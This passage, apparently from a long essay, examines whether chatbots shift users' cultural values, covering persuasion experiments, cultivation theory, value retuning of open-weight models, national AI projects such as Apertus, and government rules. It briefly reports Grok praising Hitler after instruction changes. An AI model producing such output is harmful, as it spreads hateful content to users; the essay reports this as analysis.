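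The questionnaire described people with various goals and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each person was like them. Rahman and colleagues took the average score for personal values, such as success, power and independence, and subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition, security and care for others. Someone who averaged 4.0 on personal values and 4.4 on social ones would score −0.4, which is about where the participants began.

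This score rose more after the conversations than it did in the group that had only read. The extra rise was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of it came from people giving more weight to success and power. They didn't report caring much less about others.

The effect had almost disappeared by the third questionnaire, only a few minutes later, when the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points. A conversation could still matter if somebody decided in those few minutes whether to pay a brother's fees. But this is a change in momentary priorities, with no sign of a change in lasting values.

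The comparison group also read AI-written text, so the experiment measured what conversation adds to reading, not the total effect of consulting an AI, which could be larger or smaller. Rahman and colleagues mention that in the later autocomplete research, an interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as plain text. But conversation also took more time and thought than reading, and no group talked to a person, so a friend who asked the same questions might have had the same effect.

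### Moving together without growing alike

All three models moved people in the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues didn't find that people became more alike in how they ranked their values or in the advice they gave. This makes sense if the models moved everyone by a similar amount, which would leave the differences between people unchanged.

The earlier formula instead predicts that people who start further from the model's position move further. The experiment was too small to rule that out. For each model, it could reliably detect a change in the differences between people only if they changed by at least about a quarter. An uptake of 0.1 would shrink the differences by a tenth, which the researchers could easily have missed.

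By the third questionnaire, people who had talked to a model had come to vary less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though they hadn't moved towards favouring the same values. This result is hard to interpret because part of the contrast with the reading group arose from that group becoming more varied, and because the contrast appeared only after the average shift had faded.

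All the participants lived in the United States, so the experiment can't show whether societies would converge. The gap between Nigerians and Swedes, for example, would close only if Nigerians moved further towards personal goals than Swedes did. Americans already put more weight on personal goals than most people do, and the conversations increased that weight. This suggests that the models weren't simply moving people towards average American values, though the shift could also reflect how people in any country respond when somebody asks them to talk through a choice.

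### Whether small shifts add up

Many small influences could still have a large effect over time. This is the idea behind *cultivation theory*, which the American communication scholar George Gerbner developed with colleagues from the late 1960s. Gerbner thought that testing single programmes missed the point, because television repeats much the same stories every night for years. The theory's central prediction, as Potter (1994) describes it in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, is that people who watch more television are more likely to see the world as television portrays it. Heavy viewers, for example, should overestimate their chance of encountering violence.

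Gerbner also claimed that heavy television viewing brings different groups towards a common outlook, an effect he called *mainstreaming*. In one American survey, better-off people who watched little television were much less likely than poorer people to expect violence, but better-off people who watched a lot expected it about as much as poorer people did. Researchers have since repeated cultivation studies in countries from Argentina to South Korea, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*.

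*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) found that the average correlation between viewing and beliefs, about 0.11, had remained stable over five decades despite huge changes in television. Most of the adults in these studies had already watched television for many years, so the correlation should already include any build-up of small effects, which supporters sometimes emphasize. Gerbner's supporters can reply that comparing heavy and light viewers understates the total effect, because light viewers pick up the same ideas from the heavy viewers around them. Sourati and colleagues expect people who never use a chatbot to be influenced in a similar way by those who do.

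Whether small shifts add up depends on how much of each one fades before the next. Suppose a woman starts at 3 on the earlier scale from family duty to personal wishes, and regularly consults a model whose answer is always 7. Each conversation moves her a tenth of the way towards 7. Before the next one, family and habit pull her part of the way back towards 3. After enough conversations, her position just before each one stops changing. The table shows where it settles.

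| How far she moves back between conversations | Where she settles |
|---|---|
| 90% of the way | 3.04 |
| 50% of the way | 3.4 |
| 10% of the way | 4.9 |
| 1% of the way | 6.6 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why how fast an effect fades matters more than how large it is at first. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the shift disappeared within minutes, which would put her in the top row. Other influences last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a half-hour exercise designed to make people value kindness more, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, but in those conversations the model argued against a specific factual belief and could offer evidence.

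Cultivation also requires a consistent message. Chatbots' answers vary more than television's messages do, but perhaps less than users imagine. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the model's side of the conversation varied much less between participants than the participants' side did. That consistency may not hold over a year of ordinary use, in which most requests are about things like spreadsheets and recipes and only a few touch on matters such as family obligations. Gerbner's heavy viewers, by contrast, saw crime and family life on television nearly every evening.

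### What long-term studies have measured

Researchers would have to follow the same people for years, or compare countries before and after language models spread, to find out whether ordinary use of the models changes lasting values. No published study of either kind seems to link this use to a later change in values.

Some long-term studies of AI use exist, but they address other questions. In *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025) report the first wave of a pilot study in several countries on how culture relates to AI adoption. A single wave can't show change. *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* followed 524 Chinese students for 18 months, from June 2024 to December 2025, to study how generative AI use turns into dependence. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* had people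 chat with an AI companion for five days and found little change in their general attitudes to chatbots.

In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand people to different ways of using ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and measured their loneliness and emotional dependence. Experiments of this kind are therefore feasible, and the same design could include a values questionnaire.

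The World Values Survey will not by itself show whether language models are making societies' values more alike. Most interviews in its seventh round took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An eighth round will show how values have changed since then, but it will not separate the models' effect from the effects of other changes in the same years.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

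If a future survey found that Nigerians who use chatbots every day care more about personal choice than Nigerians who never do, the chatbots might not be the cause. Daily users are probably younger, better educated and more likely to live in Lagos than in a village, and people like that tended to care more about personal choice before anyone had a chatbot. They also read more English, which exposes them to American films, British newspapers and foreign employers as well as ChatGPT. Elasmar's studies of television had the same problem with Belizeans who had cousins in Los Angeles, because the cousins could also have influenced their values.

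Researchers who compare AI users with non-users can adjust for age, education and English, but values may themselves affect who uses AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues that the direction of this effect depends on what AI means to people. People with secular and liberal values may welcome it as a sign of openness and progress, or distrust it as a tool of surveillance. Traditional people may be enthusiastic if they associate it with national strength. So the comparison could exaggerate the influence of chatbots in one country and hide it in another.

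Following the same people over time would deal with some of this, because researchers could see whether values changed after people started using a model. But the change could still come from a trend that was already under way. A student who starts using ChatGPT in her first year at university may become more liberal by her third because of the university.

Societies' values also change for reasons other than AI, and they don't always converge. In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values had grown further apart overall, though neighbouring countries had become relatively more alike. The divergence was greatest on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries had moved away from the rest. If this trend continues, the gap between Nigeria and Sweden could widen even if chatbots make it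 smaller than it would otherwise be, and researchers who looked only at the gap would conclude that the models had no effect. If the trend reverses for other reasons, they would wrongly attribute the change to the models.

A randomised experiment in at least two countries would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give some people in Lagos and some in Stockholm a chatbot for personal advice for a year, give others in both cities a chatbot limited to work tasks, and survey everyone about their values before, during and several months after that year. They would need thousands of participants to detect an effect as small as those in the television research. They would also be unable to stop some people in the comparison group from using ChatGPT on their own phones.

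## Who can change a model's values

A television station in Peru or India could dub *Dallas* or cut a scene, but it couldn't change how the characters treated each other. With an open-weight language model, anyone with suitable equipment can download the model and change the advice it gives, for example on whether to pay a brother's school fees. How much control this gives a receiving country depends on how much of the model's behavior these changes affect and on what the country still has to import to make them.

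### Four ways to change a model

The easiest way to change the values a model expresses is to give it written instructions. A bank in Lagos can do this in an afternoon with almost any model, open or closed. But the instructions don't change the model's weights, so its default values return when someone uses it without them. Naming a country in the instructions also often moves the answers only part of the way towards local opinion.

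Retuning an open-weight model on new examples changes the model itself. Many people use a shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), in which they freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, or adapter, that they can later detach. A table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers. An adapter can adjust all of them using two 4,000-by-16 tables, which contain 128,000 numbers in total, but these smaller tables can only produce corrections with a fairly simple pattern.

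Continued pretraining changes a model more deeply than training it on a few thousand example answers. The developer takes a finished model and trains it to predict billions or trillions more tokens, perhaps mostly in Thai or Hausa, which can teach it vocabulary and local facts that the example answers can't. Building a model from scratch gives the developer the most influence, because it chooses all the text, though in practice most of that text still comes from the web.

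Training a model on new values takes far less computing than pretraining it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest Swiss model, describes a stage that trained the smaller version on a written charter of values in two hours on 128 chips, or 256 chip-hours. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the original pretraining of a model that size on 15 trillion tokens would take hundreds of thousands of chip-hours. A country that can't afford to pretrain a model can still take an existing one and pay to change its values.

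### A retuning experiment

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, told three open-weight models to answer a World Values Survey question as people from China, Slovakia and the United States. The question asks how important God is in a person's life, from 1 to 10. More than half of Chinese respondents had answered 1, while 39 per cent of Americans had answered 10. The researchers sorted respondents in the three countries into 63 groups by sex, age and education, had the models answer as a member of each group, and compared 100 answers per group with the real ones.

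No model came closest to the people of the country where it was built, though Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the survey round left out. Qwen3-4B, a small model from China's Alibaba, did worst on Chinese people. It mostly answered 7 or 8 on their behalf and was off by almost four points on average.

The researchers then tuned two of the models, training an adapter for each on the most common answers of the five groups it had matched worst. These were answers to about 200 other survey questions, none about religion. Bielik, a Polish model, was trained on answers from five groups of Americans, and Qwen on answers from five groups of Chinese men. Each run took less than 15 minutes on a single chip. The table shows how many groups each model matched better afterwards.

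| Groups | Bielik, tuned on Americans | Qwen, tuned on Chinese men |
|---|---|---|
| The five used for tuning | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Other Americans | 6 of 12 | 15 of 17 |
| Other Chinese people | 3 of 23 | 2 of 18 |
| Slovaks | 20 of 23 | 9 of 23 |

Bielik's average distance from its five American groups fell by 16.8 per cent, from about 3.1 points to 2.6. But the adapter had raised the model's answers for every group. Higher answers fit the Slovaks, who are fairly religious, but increased the average distance from the Chinese by about 0.7 points, or 50.2 per cent. The five groups the model matched worst were all American before the tuning and all Chinese people over 50 afterwards.

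Tuning had the opposite of its intended effect on Qwen, whose answers on behalf of Chinese pensioners became even more religious. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small to learn the pattern, or that Alibaba's earlier tuning was too strong. But the adapters may have simply learned to give higher numbers, and learned little about anyone's culture. The training answers were themselves numbers, and both models gave higher ones after tuning, although one was trained on answers from Americans and the other on answers from men in a mostly secular country. A good check would have been to tune Bielik on Chinese answers and see whether its scores fell.

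Losses like Bielik's would matter less to a country that tuned a model only for itself. An American school could ignore Bielik's errors about retired Chinese farmers, but not its worse results for half of the other American groups. Separate adapters are one way to avoid such losses. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, which gives a single Llama model eleven adapters, each trained on a different group's writing, and lets the user choose among them. They also cite an experiment by Yuu Jinnai in which English text about Japanese morals brought a model closer to Japanese values than Japanese text with Western morals did. A ministry that only translated American examples into Hausa would therefore probably not bring a model much closer to Hausa speakers' values.

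### Grok and the values in the corpus

Zuckerman thinks the outlook of the web's writers is so deeply embedded in models that even Elon Musk's engineers can't remove it from Grok. Others have changed models' politics with little trouble. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado tuned an OpenAI model to give conservative answers, for less than $300 in computing costs. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that would discuss subjects the original avoided, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity's staff had listed about 300 censored topics and trained the model on about 40,000 prompts.

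Grok's political answers also changed. The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of it in 2025. By July, its answers had shifted to the right on more than half of them, mostly about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. That same month, Grok began praising Hitler. Its developer, xAI, blamed instructions that included not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Presumably nobody at xAI had wanted that, but the change had effects well beyond its target, much as the change to Bielik did.

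Developers can easily push a model in some direction, so Zuckerman is wrong if he means that a model's stated opinions are fixed. He has a better case if he means that developers can't change them precisely. It is much harder to change a model's answers on one subject, keep the change consistent across thousands of differently worded questions and leave its other answers alone. Christian and colleagues found that reward models kept traces of their pretraining until they had been trained on about 100,000 comparisons. In June 2025, Musk announced that he would have Grok rewrite the body of human knowledge and train on the result, which suggests that instructions hadn't given him what he wanted.

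Gaps in a model's knowledge are even harder to fix. Someone fine-tuning a model can teach it in an afternoon to put family first, but they need text or people from Srinagar to teach it how families there settle quarrels.

### Apertus

Switzerland took the most expensive route, training a model from scratch. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on openly available text, about 40 per cent of it in languages other than English, and published the weights, data and code. CSCS (2026) presented version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, as a step towards "sovereign AI" infrastructure.

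A year after the launch, Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reported four million downloads, at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a local company retuned the smaller model for the canton's government. Other users have been slower to adopt it. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* describes a test version of the company's chatbot for questions about the city of Zurich that runs on Apertus, but the public version runs on an OpenAI model. One Swiss developer told Swissinfo that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Its makers say in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that they aren't trying to compete with those models.

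The larger version of the Swiss model Apertus scored 67.2 per cent on its developers' own quiz about Switzerland, lower than the 74.3 per cent scored by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size. Both scores appear in the developers' first technical report, *Apertus* (2025).

For values, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, drawing on traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. They surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97.3 per cent of those with a view agreed that chatbots should follow each article. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because respondents did not have to choose between the charter and an alternative. The articles require clear answers, verified facts, courtesy and the prevention of harm, and people in Lagos or Texas might well have agreed with most of them too.

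The team used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge whether Apertus's replies followed the charter. For the first version, Qwen read the charter and scored replies from 1 to 9. For version 1.5, it wrote comments on how a reply could follow the charter more closely. Xu and colleagues also tried letting Apertus criticise itself. Its replies then followed the charter better, winning 73.2 per cent of comparisons, up from 67.4 per cent with Qwen. But its performance in mathematics fell by about 3 per cent, so they kept Qwen.

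Only the smaller model went through this stage. The team released the larger one without it because that model lost ability in trials, which they later traced to a configuration mistake. Skipping the stage may have made little difference. An earlier stage, which rewarded replies for general qualities such as helpfulness without reference to the charter, had already raised both models' charter scores by more than 20 points. Much of what the charter requires seems to be ordinary good behaviour in a chatbot.

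### Te Hiku Media and SEA-LION

The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, whose ten-day recording drive Zuckerman admires, built a much smaller system that transcribes speech. It is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent for mixed Māori and English, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The broadcaster also makes a pronunciation app called Rongo. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media* reports that New Zealand's government committed NZ$13 million to Te Hiku Media's language platform in 2019.

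This work gives Māori speakers control over their recordings and the tools they make from them. It doesn't replace a chatbot's Western default, because a transcription system gives no advice about marriage. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), Te Hiku's staff argue that a language's own community must lead such work to avoid bias, surveillance and bad data. A second project, described in the Waikato Herald, goes further by creating a synthetic voice in the dialect of one region, Waikato-Maniapoto, which other tribes could use as a template for theirs.

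SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from the government-funded programme AI Singapore, takes a middle route. In 2023 the team trained the first versions, which were small, from scratch on Amazon's cloud. Later versions continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 the team released one built on Qwen, which at its release ranked first among open models of its size or smaller on AI Singapore's own regional tests. Indonesian companies have built a national chatbot model, Sahabat-AI, on earlier versions. AI Singapore has also made a version from Apertus. Its director, Leslie Teo, told Swissinfo that researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model, though avoiding some data lowers performance.

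| Project | Base model | Chips | Where it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Its own | Nvidia | Swiss public supercomputer |
| Te Hiku | Its own speech models, made with foreign open-source tools | Nvidia | Includes its own cluster in Kaitāia |
| SEA-LION | Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus | Nvidia | Amazon's cloud for the first version |

Te Hiku got the chips for its cluster at half price through an Nvidia scheme, according to the Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science*. All three projects rely on Nvidia, an American company, and either it or the American government can cut off the supply. Relying on a foreign base model is different because the model, unlike a chip, comes with default views on subjects such as arranged marriage. Its developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new models, and within a year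 or two the old ones will look very weak.

### Governments as tuners

Since August 2023, China's interim rules on generative AI have required services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned them from producing content that incites people to subvert the state or harms national unity. The Communist Party's list of those values has twelve items, including democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. People almost anywhere would agree with most of them, as with the articles of the Swiss charter, so their effect depends on who decides what they mean.

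A technical standard from 2024 requires companies to check their models with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. A company therefore can't comply just by making its model refuse every question about politics.

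This protects Chinese users from an American company's account of their country. It also gives a Tibetan student the Party's account of Tibet in the same patient tone as help with algebra. Zuckerman cites Ifat Gazia's research on the online censorship of Uyghurs, which is harder to notice because video bloggers fill the gap with the government's claim that nobody is oppressing Uyghurs. Gramsci would have recognised this arrangement, in which the licensing rules coerce companies while the student gets a helpful answer that she has little reason to question.

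In the United States, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025, on the same day as the order promoting AI exports. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers must not build into a model's answers. It is much narrower than China's rules. Companies can sell any model to other customers, and can meet some of the requirements by disclosing their instructions to the model. Still, the order defines neutrality by singling out one side's ideas. A company that didn't want to maintain two versions might also give everyone the one that suits its largest customer, and an American political dispute would then affect the answers that a user in Nairobi gets.

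Any government that wanted a national model would face the same problem. Nigeria's government could tune one to protect Nigerians from Californian assumptions, but it would have to decide whether the model should reflect the values of Lagos or Kano more closely. On homosexuality, the majority view matches the law, which has banned same-sex marriage since 2014, with prison terms of up to 14 years. A foreign model's default answer might be the only sympathetic one available to a gay teenager in Kano, who would lose it if a model tuned to the majority view replaced the foreign one. As in the UNESCO dispute, the state that keeps foreign influence out also decides what replaces it.

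### Sharing the decision

Developers could instead ask the public what values a model should have. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which about a thousand Americans wrote and voted on statements, which the researchers turned into principles. A model tuned on these principles had good results, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes as pointing towards a more democratic way of shaping models.

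The list of rejected statements gives some reason for doubt. The researchers left out statements with low overall support, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", and statements that divided the main groups of opinion. They rejected both the statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights and the opposing statement that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The woman in Lagos and her husband are arguing about more or less the same question. A method that keeps only what most people agree on leaves such questions to the model's default behavior, and adding a thousand Nigerians to the thousand Americans consulted probably wouldn't settle this one.

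Researchers who favour *pluralistic alignment* want models to accommodate different values rather than settle on a single agreed answer. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three versions of the idea. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever outlook the user asks for, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would.

Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *WorldView-Bench*, tested something close to the first. They asked GPT-4o 175 questions and had a classifier work out which cultural perspectives each answer drew on. Their score is a form of entropy:

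score = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *k*

Here *p* is a perspective's share of the answer and *k* is the number of perspectives. An answer from a single perspective scores 0, and one split equally among all of them scores 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.13. Instructions to consider many worldviews raised this to 0.26, and a system that combined answers from several copies of the model, each representing a different culture, reached 0.94.

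The design nearly guarantees the last figure, because a system that assigns one speaker to each culture will mention every culture. The score also doesn't measure whether the speakers represented their cultures accurately. An even spread isn't always useful, either. Somebody who asks how to behave at a Yoruba naming ceremony doesn't need equal time for Confucian and Nordic views. But the woman in Lagos might well be glad of an answer that covered her savings, the uncle and her duties as an elder sister, and left the choice to her.

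Better ratings might help with the other two versions. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 models, and found that the people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. They traced part of the problem to the way developers collect ratings. If a rater in India has to choose between two similar answers, her choice can't show that she would have preferred a different kind. When the researchers generated more varied answers for people to rate, models could learn a wider range of preferences from the ratings. They published about 200,000 such comparisons. This makes it possible to tune models for pluralism, but companies still decide whether to do it.

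### When convergence is a wrong

Critics of cultural imperialism often treat several complaints as one, though they call for different remedies. The most serious is imposition, which requires that someone's will was disregarded. Tomlinson objected on this ground to applying the word to viewers who chose to watch *Dallas*. Nor have values been imposed on a Nigerian adult who prefers ChatGPT's advice to her aunts'. A pupil whose education ministry has built every lesson around one foreign chatbot comes much closer, even if the chatbot's values are admirable, because neither she nor her parents had any say.

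Variety can disappear without anyone imposing a change. If every chemist freely adopts the same English style, or every young couple the same idea of a good marriage, the world loses something, but it is hard to say who has been wronged. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006) that cultures matter because they matter to people, so outsiders can't ask people to keep up a way of life for the sake of the world's diversity. That seems right about individuals, but it doesn't settle what to do when each person gains by joining the majority and everyone would have preferred that fewer did, which is the trap that Thejaswi and colleagues described. Public funding for a minority language is a reasonable response that forces nobody to speak it.

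Misrepresenting a society is wrong even if nobody's values change. If a model describes a generic poor country instead of Srinagar, a Kashmiri can object that it is inaccurate, and the obvious remedy is more and better local text. But some communities don't want to supply that text. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig objects to companies that take and sell Māori knowledge without consent, and says that it should stay in Māori hands. A company can't satisfy both complaints by collecting more data. It would have to ask first and accept that some communities will refuse.

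Unequal service is the most straightforward of these complaints. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that Google and OpenAI make tools for Māori with poor pronunciation and without involving proficient speakers. It is unfair to charge someone the same price for a worse product, even if no one's culture changes as a result. But fixing this could make values converge faster, because people will use a chatbot more once it speaks their language properly.

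The people who change also welcome some convergence. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed Indian villages as cable television arrived in the early 2000s. Women whose villages got cable became less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. Few critics of cultural imperialism would want to reverse these changes. The most popular programmes were Indian serials about city families, so the influence was hardly foreign, but it did make villages more like cities.

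Calling such changes Western can itself be a way of silencing people. The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, complained in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997) that opponents dismissed Indian feminists as Westernised, though their politics came from what they had seen happen to their own mothers. Governments don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western on women's rights either. Nigeria ratified the United Nations convention on discrimination against women in 1985, while the United States, which signed it in 1980, has never ratified it.

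A follower of Gramsci would answer that the influence that changes people's values can also lead them to welcome the change. This is true, but it applies equally to their original values, which families and clergy had often enforced with heavier penalties than a chatbot can impose. A more useful test is whether people could have found other answers, knew roughly whose assumptions they were getting, and can still go back if they regret the change. By that test, a chatbot gives the woman in Lagos an option when it tells her she is allowed to say no, but keeps one from her if it never mentions the uncle.

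Measures of convergence can't capture this distinction. If Nigeria and Sweden moved one point closer on whether a man may beat his wife, and one point closer on whether an elder sister should pay her brother's fees, a researcher comparing their survey answers would count the two changes as equal.
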